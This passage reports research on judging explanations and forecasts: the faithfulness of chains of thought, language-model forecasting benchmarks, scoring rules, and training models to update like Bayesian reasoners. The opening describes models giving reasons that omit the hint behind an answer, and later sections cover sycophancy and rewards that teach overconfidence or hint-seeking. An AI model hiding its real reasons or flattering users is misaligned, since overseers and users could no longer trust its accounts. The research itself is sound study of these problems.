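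Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after losing half of its reasoning, the missing half probably wasn't needed. The results depended on the model, the task and the structure of the chain. The paper also describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning, although the test used only hints about which answer someone else favoured.

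A faithful chain of thought can still lead to a wrong answer, for example through an arithmetic mistake. But a reader who finds the mistake has good reason to doubt the answer, because the model relied on that step. An unfaithful chain may contain no mistake, because if a model chose an answer based on a professor's supposed opinion and then gave other reasons, those reasons could all be true and consistent with each other. The flaw would be the omission of the professor's opinion, and readers in Park and colleagues' experiment were most likely to miss omissions.

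## Forecasts from news stories and from base rates

A reader who cannot tell whether an explanation is sound can sometimes check it against later events. Forecasters state a probability before anyone knows the outcome, often with a story about how it will come about. The quality of the story doesn't affect the outcome, so forecasts are a good way to measure how much stories help or hurt judgment.

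The inside view starts from the story of the particular case, including the founder's plans and how nervous the lenders are. The outside view starts from how often the event happened in a reference class, which is a group of similar cases. For the imagined firm, the outside view gives a 0.15 chance of failure.

Bayes' rule combines the outside view with the inside view. The outside view supplies the prior odds, and the details of the case supply the likelihood ratio. Forecasters go wrong when they use the inside view to replace the base rate instead of adjusting it. The outside view can also be hard to apply, because every case belongs to many classes. Once the founder and the lenders have gone, the firm belongs both to a class in which 15% fail and to a narrower one in which 60% do.

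### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − o)²

Lower scores are better. If the firm survives, a forecast that gave failure a probability of 0.15 scores 0.15², or 0.0225, and a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.36. If the firm fails, the scores are 0.7225 and 0.16. One outcome is weak evidence of who reasons better, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

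Someone who gives the same probability q every time, when the events happen at a rate b, gets an average score of

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

A forecaster who answers 0.15 for each of the hundred firms scores 0.1275. One who answers 0.6 for each, because the story of the founder and the lenders sounds right, scores 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. But a forecaster who finds out which 15 firms have lost their founder and lenders, and answers 0.6 for those and 0.07 for the rest, scores about 0.09. News about individual cases helps a forecaster who also keeps track of how common failure is.

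### Small models reading the news

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether small language models use news this way. It used 500 questions from prediction platforms, which are websites where people bet on or estimate the chances of future events. Only 15% resolved yes, meaning that the event happened. The models, Qwen2.5 and Hermes 3, have 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each question, a model wrote search queries, rated and summarised articles from the 60 days before the forecast date, and then reasoned to a probability five times. The forecast was the median of those five probabilities.

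The fourth column of the table shows the score, calculated with the formula above, that a forecaster would get by always giving the model's average forecast. The last column shows the chance that a question that resolved yes received a higher forecast than one that resolved no, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Score for always giving that average | Chance of ranking a yes above a no |
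|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.160 | 0.707 |
| Qwen, news | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.722 |
| Qwen, news, base-rate prompt and stricter selection | 0.39 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.744 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.200 | 0.719 |
| Hermes, news | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.236 | 0.750 |
| Always 15% | 0.15 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.5 |

Reading the news made Qwen's score much worse, but if anything, the model got slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. The third and fourth columns are close in every row, so nearly all of the worsening came from forecasts that were too high overall. Similarly, the judge models that read explanations shifted their thresholds, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed.

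Always answering 15% beat every version of both models, even though it treats every question the same. The comparison slightly overstates how well the outside view would have done, since nobody knew beforehand that exactly 15% of the questions would resolve yes. A forecaster who guessed 25% every time would still have scored about 0.14. Market prices on the same questions scored 0.074, so the information needed to do much better existed.

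Lu and Zhang describe the effect of news as an optimism bias that grows with the number of articles. Forecasts averaged 0.20 when the system had no articles and 0.46 when it had three to five. An article about a possible event usually describes how it could come about, and few journalists report that nothing has changed. In one case, genuine reports of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump led the model to make a badly wrong forecast.

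The averages could also mean that the news made the model stop using the base rate and fall back to 0.5, as people did after reading about Dick or the mayor's reward. Optimism and a pull towards 0.5 would both raise forecasts on questions that mostly resolve no. A set of questions that mostly resolve yes would separate the two explanations, because optimism would raise those forecasts and a pull towards 0.5 would lower them.

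In the base-rate prompt, the researchers told Qwen that most such questions resolve no and that "news coverage discussing a possibility is not evidence that it will happen". The second claim is too strong, since coverage is often weak evidence. The score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, but the prompt may account for only part of the improvement because the researchers also selected articles more strictly, keeping at most five instead of ten and requiring them to be more relevant. Even with both changes, the model did worse than it had with no news and no special prompt.

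Another remedy was to have the model make a separate forecast from each article. Vanilla Qwen's score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 when it took the median of these forecasts and one made without any article. Articles that each make an event seem a little more likely may be more convincing when a model reads them as one story.

### Stronger systems and better searches

Some news should change a forecast completely. On June 27, 2025, Elon Musk announced that the language model Grok 4 would come out just after July 4. The market's odds of a release before the end of the year jumped to 95–99%, and the model did come out by then. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) use this example in *AIA Forecaster* to explain why a forecasting system needs a good search tool.

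Their system runs several copies of a language model that search independently, each choosing what to look up next based on what it has read. A supervising model then looks for disagreements between the copies and runs more searches, often for a base rate, to settle them. On the 498 questions of an early version of ForecastBench, a test that compares models with people, the system scored 0.1076. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.1110, a difference that could be due to chance. The general public scored 0.1451.

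In a simplified version of the system, searching improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140. On prediction-market questions, with the market prices hidden, it improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085. The gain depended on how the model searched. With the weaker of two search tools and three queries written in advance, the score was 0.1217, hardly better than without search. Lu and Zhang's models also wrote their queries in advance, so their poor results may reflect the search method as well as the models' size.

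In tests on past events, a search may return an article written after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked information this way, which could make searching look somewhat more useful than it is. On 1,610 harder questions from busy markets, their system scored 0.1258 and the market 0.1106. Averaging the system's forecasts with the market's did better than either alone, so the system's forecasts contained information that the market's did not.

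Alur and colleagues also found that language models give forecasts too close to 0.5, a bias unrelated to news. A model might answer 0.6, for example, when 0.85 would be right. The system corrects this with a formula that pushes forecasts away from 0.5. A simple version squares the odds, turning 0.33 (odds of 1 to 2) into 0.2 (1 to 4). A correction like this would have helped Qwen's forecasts without news, but it barely changes a forecast of 0.49.

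When Alur and colleagues first asked a supervisor model to weigh up all the individual forecasts, its forecast was less accurate than a simple average. The model gave too much weight to outlying opinions, perhaps because an unusual forecast comes with a more striking argument. Having the supervisor look for missing facts instead of judging arguments solved the problem.

Whether news helps may also depend on the subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets. The table shows the share of yes-or-no answers that were correct, averaged across the four models.

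| Subject | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each subject had only 25 questions, so chance may explain several of these differences. Overall, news lowered accuracy from about 64% to 62%. Only GPT-5, the newest of the four models, improved, from 63% to 66%. The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics, although it was right 88% of the time. If its answers had matched its probabilities, its score could not have been worse than 0.34, so the calculation may have treated some confident answers of "no" as confident answers of "yes".

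Karkar and Chopra traced some mistakes to particular headlines. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, a model answered no. After reading that a rise to 150% was "likely", it answered yes, although a rumoured tariff takes effect only after an official decision. Another model gave a probability of 0.34 that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. It raised this to 0.54 after reading about record highs, but the index stayed below that level. The second example is weak evidence of bias, since a rising market does make a high price more likely and 0.54 is close to even odds.

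Newer models gain more consistently. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket and asked 12 models for forecasts at several dates as the news came in. Tools for searching, reading and calculating improved the Brier scores of all 12. With these tools, the models' average score improved from 0.670 in the opening third of an event to 0.606 in the final third. Without them, the forecasts did not improve over time. Most of these questions had more than two options, so the scores are not comparable with the others here. The largest gains came when models found the most new evidence, as one would expect if they were learning from the news and not just reacting to its tone.

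The choice of questions also helped the models. Ye and colleagues kept only events with enough news coverage to support an informed forecast and dropped those the market already considered nearly settled, which would have given models fewer chances to overreact to thin or speculative coverage. All 12 models still did worse than the market, which scored 0.498 against the best model's 0.546 (lower is better). Letting the models carry a written summary of their beliefs from one date to the next reduced the resources needed for research, but it improved the forecasts of only six.

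### Models against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead on ForecastBench and estimated that models would catch up in November 2026. In July, before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with one from the company Cassi AI at the top.

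Half of ForecastBench's questions are generated from databases, such as whether a share price will rise. These suit the outside view, because a model can look up how often similar changes happened before. The other half come from prediction markets and more often concern one-off events, where a forecaster has to judge a particular story. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on these as well. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

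Forecasters also saw each question's market price, which is a summary of other people's judgments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the objection is reasonable. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates what a forecaster would score by copying the price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index where higher is better and always answering 0.5 scores 50.

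| Forecaster on market questions, August 2026 | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| The same models, not shown it | 51.5 |

Cassi's system and the superforecasters both seem to have improved on the price, but 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they had been given. Many models would therefore have done better by repeating the price in the prompt than by reasoning about the case, although the entries include many old and weak models.

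A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids part of this problem by hiding its professional forecasters' answers from the models. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best automated forecasters, using a score on which zero means equal accuracy. The automated team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual system.

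Metaculus also enters its own models, with instructions that combine the two views. Each model must describe what will happen if nothing changes, then a scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes". The instructions include a reminder that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". These entries often placed near the top in earlier seasons, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026, so other developers have evidently found improvements beyond a reminder about base rates.

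Despite parity on these questions, models may be weaker on other kinds of forecast. The story of the failing firm depends on conditional probabilities, such as how likely the lenders are to withdraw if the founder quits. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that models were still behind top superforecasters. A model can therefore be more accurate about whether firms fail than about the steps that would lead one to fail.

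### Forecasts of AI progress

The small models that read the news expected too much to happen, while people forecasting AI progress have mostly expected too little. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

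| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
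| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| When AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, though formal validation could take years |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 25 years since a foundation announced the prizes, or about a 4% chance per year, so the forecast was close to the human base rate. He adds that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI.

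Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that in 2022 experts expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. An AI did so in 2025. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that forecasters in an earlier contest with cash prizes also underestimated progress on AI tests.

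Other forecasts were accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in one survey was that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a test of hacking skill was 20 percentage points too low. Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

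### When a past base rate stops applying

A base rate is useful only while the process behind it stays the same, and a change in that process may not show up in a forecaster's record. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic each year. Until one happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly says 2%. The chance of 30 years without a pandemic is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, so the worse forecaster is more likely than not to still be ahead by then.

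Even if a pandemic strikes in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 2% each year scores only slightly better than the one who said 0%, with an average Brier score of 0.0196 against 0.02. Good scores on ordinary questions are therefore weak evidence about who will recognise a rare break with the past. Sempere suggests that forecasters may have adapted to a long period of slow technological change. His own group of forecasters expected more from AI than those the Forecasting Research Institute chose for a survey, so forecasters with strong records on short-term questions can still disagree about AI.

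People have announced the end of many trends that then continued, so a coherent story about why this time is different is weak evidence that a trend has ended. Results that would be unlikely if the old trend still held are better evidence. Suppose one in twenty such announcements turns out to be right, which gives prior odds of 1 to 19. A test result ten times as probable under the new trend as under the old one raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 0.34. A second, independent result of the same strength raises the probability to about 0.84.

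Todd's account of his mistakes fits this picture. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace, so his forecasts often fell about halfway between the two. That was reasonable given the evidence he had. If a slow trend implies a score of 20% on some test, a fast one implies 60%, and the two are equally likely, then 40% is a sensible estimate even though it will probably be off by 20 points. By the end of 2025 he had put more weight on the faster trend, and his forecasts improved.

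His other mistake was about arithmetic. When a test score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects another two points from 10% will forecast 12% instead of 20%.

In the case of AI tests, the older rate of progress stopped being a good guide, but the outside view did not fail altogether. A forecaster who extended the recent trend was also reasoning from a reference class, though a newer one, and would have done well without any story about why AI was speeding up. The experts who had the inside story did not reliably do better. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with truly new ideas. This account of how mathematics works was plausible, but it made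 his forecast worse.

The number of misses also overstates the evidence, because the misses were not fully independent. Scores on mathematics and programming tests, revenue and solved problems all rose partly because the same models improved. Some experts Alexander mentions deny that AI is unusually hard to forecast. The forecasts of employment and economic output show that the difficulty depends on what is being forecast. Forecasters who expected these to continue much as before were right, during the same 18 months and about the same technology.

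## Training and testing models to weigh evidence

Forecasters can improve by comparing their predictions with what happened. Developers can train language models on such comparisons too, but the training has to reward weighing the evidence well rather than telling a good story about it. Researchers have tried rewarding models for copying an ideal Bayesian reasoner, for stating accurate probabilities, and for giving answers that agree with one another.

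### Imitating an ideal reasoner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a task in which Bayes' rule determines the best guess. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller never explains its choices, so the model has to infer the reasons.

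A program called the Bayesian Assistant serves as the ideal reasoner. It starts with 624 possible sets of preferences for the traveller, all treated as equally likely. If the traveller picks a cheap flight with two stops, the program rules out the sets that would have led to another choice and bases its next recommendation on the rest. On new flights, it picks the traveller's favourite 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for random guessing.

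Language models learned much less from the same choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 45% to 51% over the five rounds, and Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%. People improved from 39% to 47%. Asking the models to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds instead of five made no meaningful difference.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) three small models on records of an assistant recommending flights to travellers. One set of records came from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other came from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

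| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
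| | Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The fallible teacher was better every time. The models had trained only on flights but also improved on hotels and shopping, so they had learned something more general. The shopping task used real products with written descriptions, which would make an exact Bayesian program hard to write.

A model learns more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses than from correct answers, even though some of the guesses are wrong. Suppose a traveller likes expensive flights. In the first round, the all-knowing assistant recommends the most expensive one, although nothing the model has seen points to it. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on evidence that the model can see too, so the same evidence always leads to the same guess. With enough examples, the noise in the correct answers should average out, so the Bayesian Assistant's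 main advantage may be that its guesses contain less of it.

The researchers also recruited 500 people to choose flights. The original models predicted their choices well from the start, because most people like cheap flights and the models could guess that without evidence about the individual. But these models didn't improve as they saw more choices, while the fine-tuned ones did. The participants' choices sometimes contradicted their stated preferences, and the models trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses outperformed the Bayesian Assistant with them.

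A model could learn to give such answers without learning to weigh evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues investigated this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026) by examining the internals of the fine-tuned Gemma models. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change either model's performance. In this respect they behaved better than the mock jurors in the Johnson trial and the models that diagnosed patients one observation at a time.

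Simple classifiers could read estimates of the traveller's preferences from both models' internal activity, but did so more accurately for the Bayes-trained model. To find out whether the models used these estimates, the researchers inserted the activity pattern for a particular preference, such as a strong liking for low prices. They then checked whether each recommendation changed exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would have. The Bayes-trained model passed this test 77% of the time and the other model 52%, which is about chance.

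In another test, the researchers used the exact formula to calculate the best flight from the preferences they had read from each model. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 84% to 86% for the Bayes-trained model, and from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers. The model trained on correct answers therefore contained information about the traveller that it did not use in its recommendations. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the Bayes-trained model makes nearly the best use of its estimates, and that most of its remaining errors come from inaccurate estimates.

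These models are small and don't use long chains of thought, and all the evidence in the flight task is relevant. No round includes a persuasive story about the traveller's preferences, such as why they would favour morning departures. The results show that training can teach a model to accumulate evidence, but they don't yet show that such a model would resist a good story with little evidence behind it.

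### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can't write a Bayesian Assistant for a war or an election because nobody can list all the hypotheses. They can instead reward a model for the accuracy of its stated probabilities, either by waiting for the outcome or by using events that happened after its training data ends. The model has to get the highest expected reward when it states its actual estimate.

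The Brier score does this. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of p and a forecaster reports q. The event happens with probability p, for a penalty of (1 − q)², and otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if q equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) calls any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

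Under some reasonable-looking scores, honest reporting isn't the best strategy. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), a forecaster who thinks the event has a 60% chance of happening would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 but only 0.4 for reporting 1. Training a model on this score would therefore teach it to overstate its confidence.

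A proper scoring rule also penalizes the conjunction effect. Hess and Levine describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues showing that for any set of forecasts that breaks the rules of probability, another set obeys them and scores better whatever happens. The listener who gave the imagined firm a 0.15 chance of failing, and the story of its failure a 0.2 chance, would have scored better by giving both 0.175. The table shows the sum of the two Brier penalties.

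| What happens | Penalty for 0.15 and 0.2 | Penalty for 0.175 and 0.175 |
|---|---|---|
| The firm fails as in the story | 1.36250 | 1.36125 |
| The firm fails in another way | 0.76250 | 0.71125 |
| The firm survives | 0.06250 | 0.06125 |

The second pair always scores better, though only slightly in two of the three cases. Training on such scores would therefore push a model towards probabilistic coherence, but only weakly when the violation is small. Much of the pressure to judge stories correctly would have to come from stories that turn out to be false.

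*Everything Is Prediction* points out that language models already train on a proper scoring rule, log loss, when they learn to predict text. But log loss rewards honest probabilities for the next word, not for events in the world.

To reward probabilities for events, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, turned about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A model had to name an answer and give the probability q that it was right. Another model checked the answer against the article. The scoring part of the reward was

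1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong

If the answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, the expected reward is again highest when q = p. It then equals p², so an answer that is more likely to be right gets a higher expected reward.

Chandak and colleagues found that this reward was not enough, because it discouraged models from exploring possible answers to hard questions. A likely reason is that, under the formula, a model that improves its chance of being right from 0.05 to 0.10 raises its expected reward by only 0.0075. Rewarding correct answers alone harmed calibration, since a right answer then received the same reward whatever probability the model gave it. The researchers combined the two rewards. The same improvement then adds a further 0.05, and an honest q still maximizes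 the expected reward because the extra reward doesn't depend on q.

A version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, trained to forecast events, matched much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration when tested on events from May to August 2025, after its training questions ended. The training also made its long-range forecasts more consistent with each other and improved its calibration on tests unrelated to forecasting.

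This work built on simpler methods. Halawi and colleagues (2024) had trained models to imitate chains of thought that led to better forecasts than the market's. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues rewarded models directly using Brier scores on yes-or-no questions, and Damani and colleagues extended this method to short answers in other subjects.

A model that reasons badly will still answer yes-or-no questions correctly about half the time if both outcomes are equally common, and the reward then reinforces the bad reasoning. For example, a model might predict a firm's bankruptcy based on a story about its founder's departure, and be rewarded when the firm fails because of a warehouse fire. Such luck is rarer when questions have many possible answers, but the reward still depends only on the answer and its probability, not on whether the chain of thought is sound.

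The questions also need careful checking. Many of the generated questions gave away their own answers, and training on them made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for hints. A skewed set could cause a similar problem. If few of the events happened, as with Lu and Zhang's questions, a model could improve its score by always giving a low probability, without learning to judge individual stories.

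### Making answers agree with one another

Many questions never resolve, and others are too hard for people to grade. Some researchers therefore use the consistency of a model's judgments as a signal, since checking it doesn't require knowing the answers.

The most direct way to train a model to weigh evidence is to ask for its own probabilities and train it to combine them correctly. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small models gradually became more probabilistically coherent when trained on texts they had generated. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, applied the idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They ask a model how probable an outcome is before it sees some evidence, and how probable that evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. Bayes' rule then gives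 the probability the model should assign to the outcome after seeing the evidence.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives an outcome a probability of 0.5, then sees evidence that it considers 60% likely if the outcome happens and 40% likely if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, its new probability should be 0.6. If it answers 0.9 after the user predicts the outcome, it has probably moved too far. Since a user's opinion can be real evidence, Atwell and colleagues also test the model with the same opinion attributed to somebody else, and count only the extra shift when the opinion is the user's as sycophancy. Training models to match the answers Bayes' rule gives from their own probabilities reduced both sycophancy and errors in updating. But a model can pass this test even if its prior is absurd.

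An earlier method looked for truth inside the model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, gave a model the same question with each answer attached, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to assign each version a probability of being true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, never shows the probe a correct answer. It adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

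(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

Here p₁ is the probability for the "yes" version and p₂ for the "no" version. The first term is zero when the two add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% when the researchers asked the models directly and corrected for any preference for one answer. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's stayed above 82%. Burns and colleagues took this as a first sign that correct information can be recovered from a model even when its answers are false.

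The formula has no term for truth, however. A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true gets the same score as one that labels them all correctly. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using whichever of the two labelings was more accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much broader. Questions can be sorted into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an even number of letters. A probe that gives "yes" a probability of 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and does the reverse for "no", makes both terms zero. A probe can therefore score perfectly with any yes-or-no pattern. The researchers also ran experiments, because the proof doesn't show that training will find an irrelevant pattern.

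Researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. Many of the probes then detected which word had been added and did no better than chance at detecting whether the review was positive. In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and stated her opinion of each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the opinion expressed in the review.

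Hess and Levine propose training probes on many related claims, so that the probabilities of "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B" must also be consistent with each other. This would rule out patterns like the random words, but not necessarily Alice's opinions. A person's opinions can be mistaken and still satisfy every rule of probability, and coherentism faces the same objection because consistent beliefs can be false.

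### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, obtained much better results with a method called internal coherence maximization. It starts from a pile of unlabelled claims, for example proposed solutions to maths problems, and looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of ln P(each label, given all the others)) − number of contradictions

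The model supplies the probabilities. If it gives each of ten labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other nine, the sum is about −1.1, compared with about −5.1 if each probability is 0.6. Labelling everything "true" would make the labels easy to predict, so the second part subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled "true". The constant α sets the balance between the two parts.

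There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so the program starts by labeling about eight claims at random. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the most probable label according to the model, given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid settling too soon on a poor set of labels.

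Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones at checking maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on labels from paid workers at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The researchers also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

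C. I. Lewis's argument about witnesses helps explain this success. A model trained on a great deal of mostly accurate text will have learned how true statements support one another, so a set of labels that follows the truth will be easy for it to predict. But the labels are not independent witnesses, because they all come from one model and the search revises each to fit the others, much as the mock jurors in the Quest case revised their opinions.

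The method can therefore settle on any pattern that comes naturally to the model. Labels that follow "what most people believe" or "what a conspiracy theorist would say" could also be predictable. But the method can't find a pattern that the model has no basis for predicting. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. When the prompt asked only which poem was better, the method did no better than guessing.

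### A theory of why it works

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that this method does roughly the same thing as debate between copies of a model and training a model on its own output. Each searches for a set of answers to which the model assigns a high joint probability. The paper calls the logarithm of that probability "coherence", which differs from both narrative coherence and probabilistic coherence in their usual senses. The more coherent a set of answers is by this measure, the fewer bits it takes to describe. A set with probability 0.3 takes about 1.7 bits, and one with probability 0.175 takes about 2.5.

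In their example, the probability that a person uses mayonnaise on both burgers and fries is 0.3, and the probability that they use mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries is 0.175. But mustard is the better guess for burgers alone, at 0.35 against 0.3, and ketchup is the better guess for fries alone by the same margin. Guessing mayonnaise for both, the most probable pair, gets 0.6 answers right on average, while guessing mustard and ketchup gets 0.7. Choosing the answers that fit together best therefore gives the best chance of getting every answer right, but can get fewer right on average.

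The central theorem applies when a model also has some correct answers to learn from and the method balances accuracy on those answers against brevity. It shows that one guarantee of worst-case accuracy is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produces the true answers. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues infer that a model trained on a huge amount of text is the best available choice.

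For a model that learns from 1,000 correct answers, a related bound in the paper guarantees an accuracy of at least 77%, with 95% confidence, if the model could describe the whole truth in 10 bits. If it would need 100 bits, the guarantee falls to 36%. The method thus works to the extent that the model can already describe the truth in few bits, and its guarantee is weak for a true but surprising account.

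The researchers acknowledge that the theorem's better guarantee does not necessarily mean better results in typical cases, and that they have not compared their method with competing ones. Their explanation of why the method works with no correct answers at all is a conjecture.

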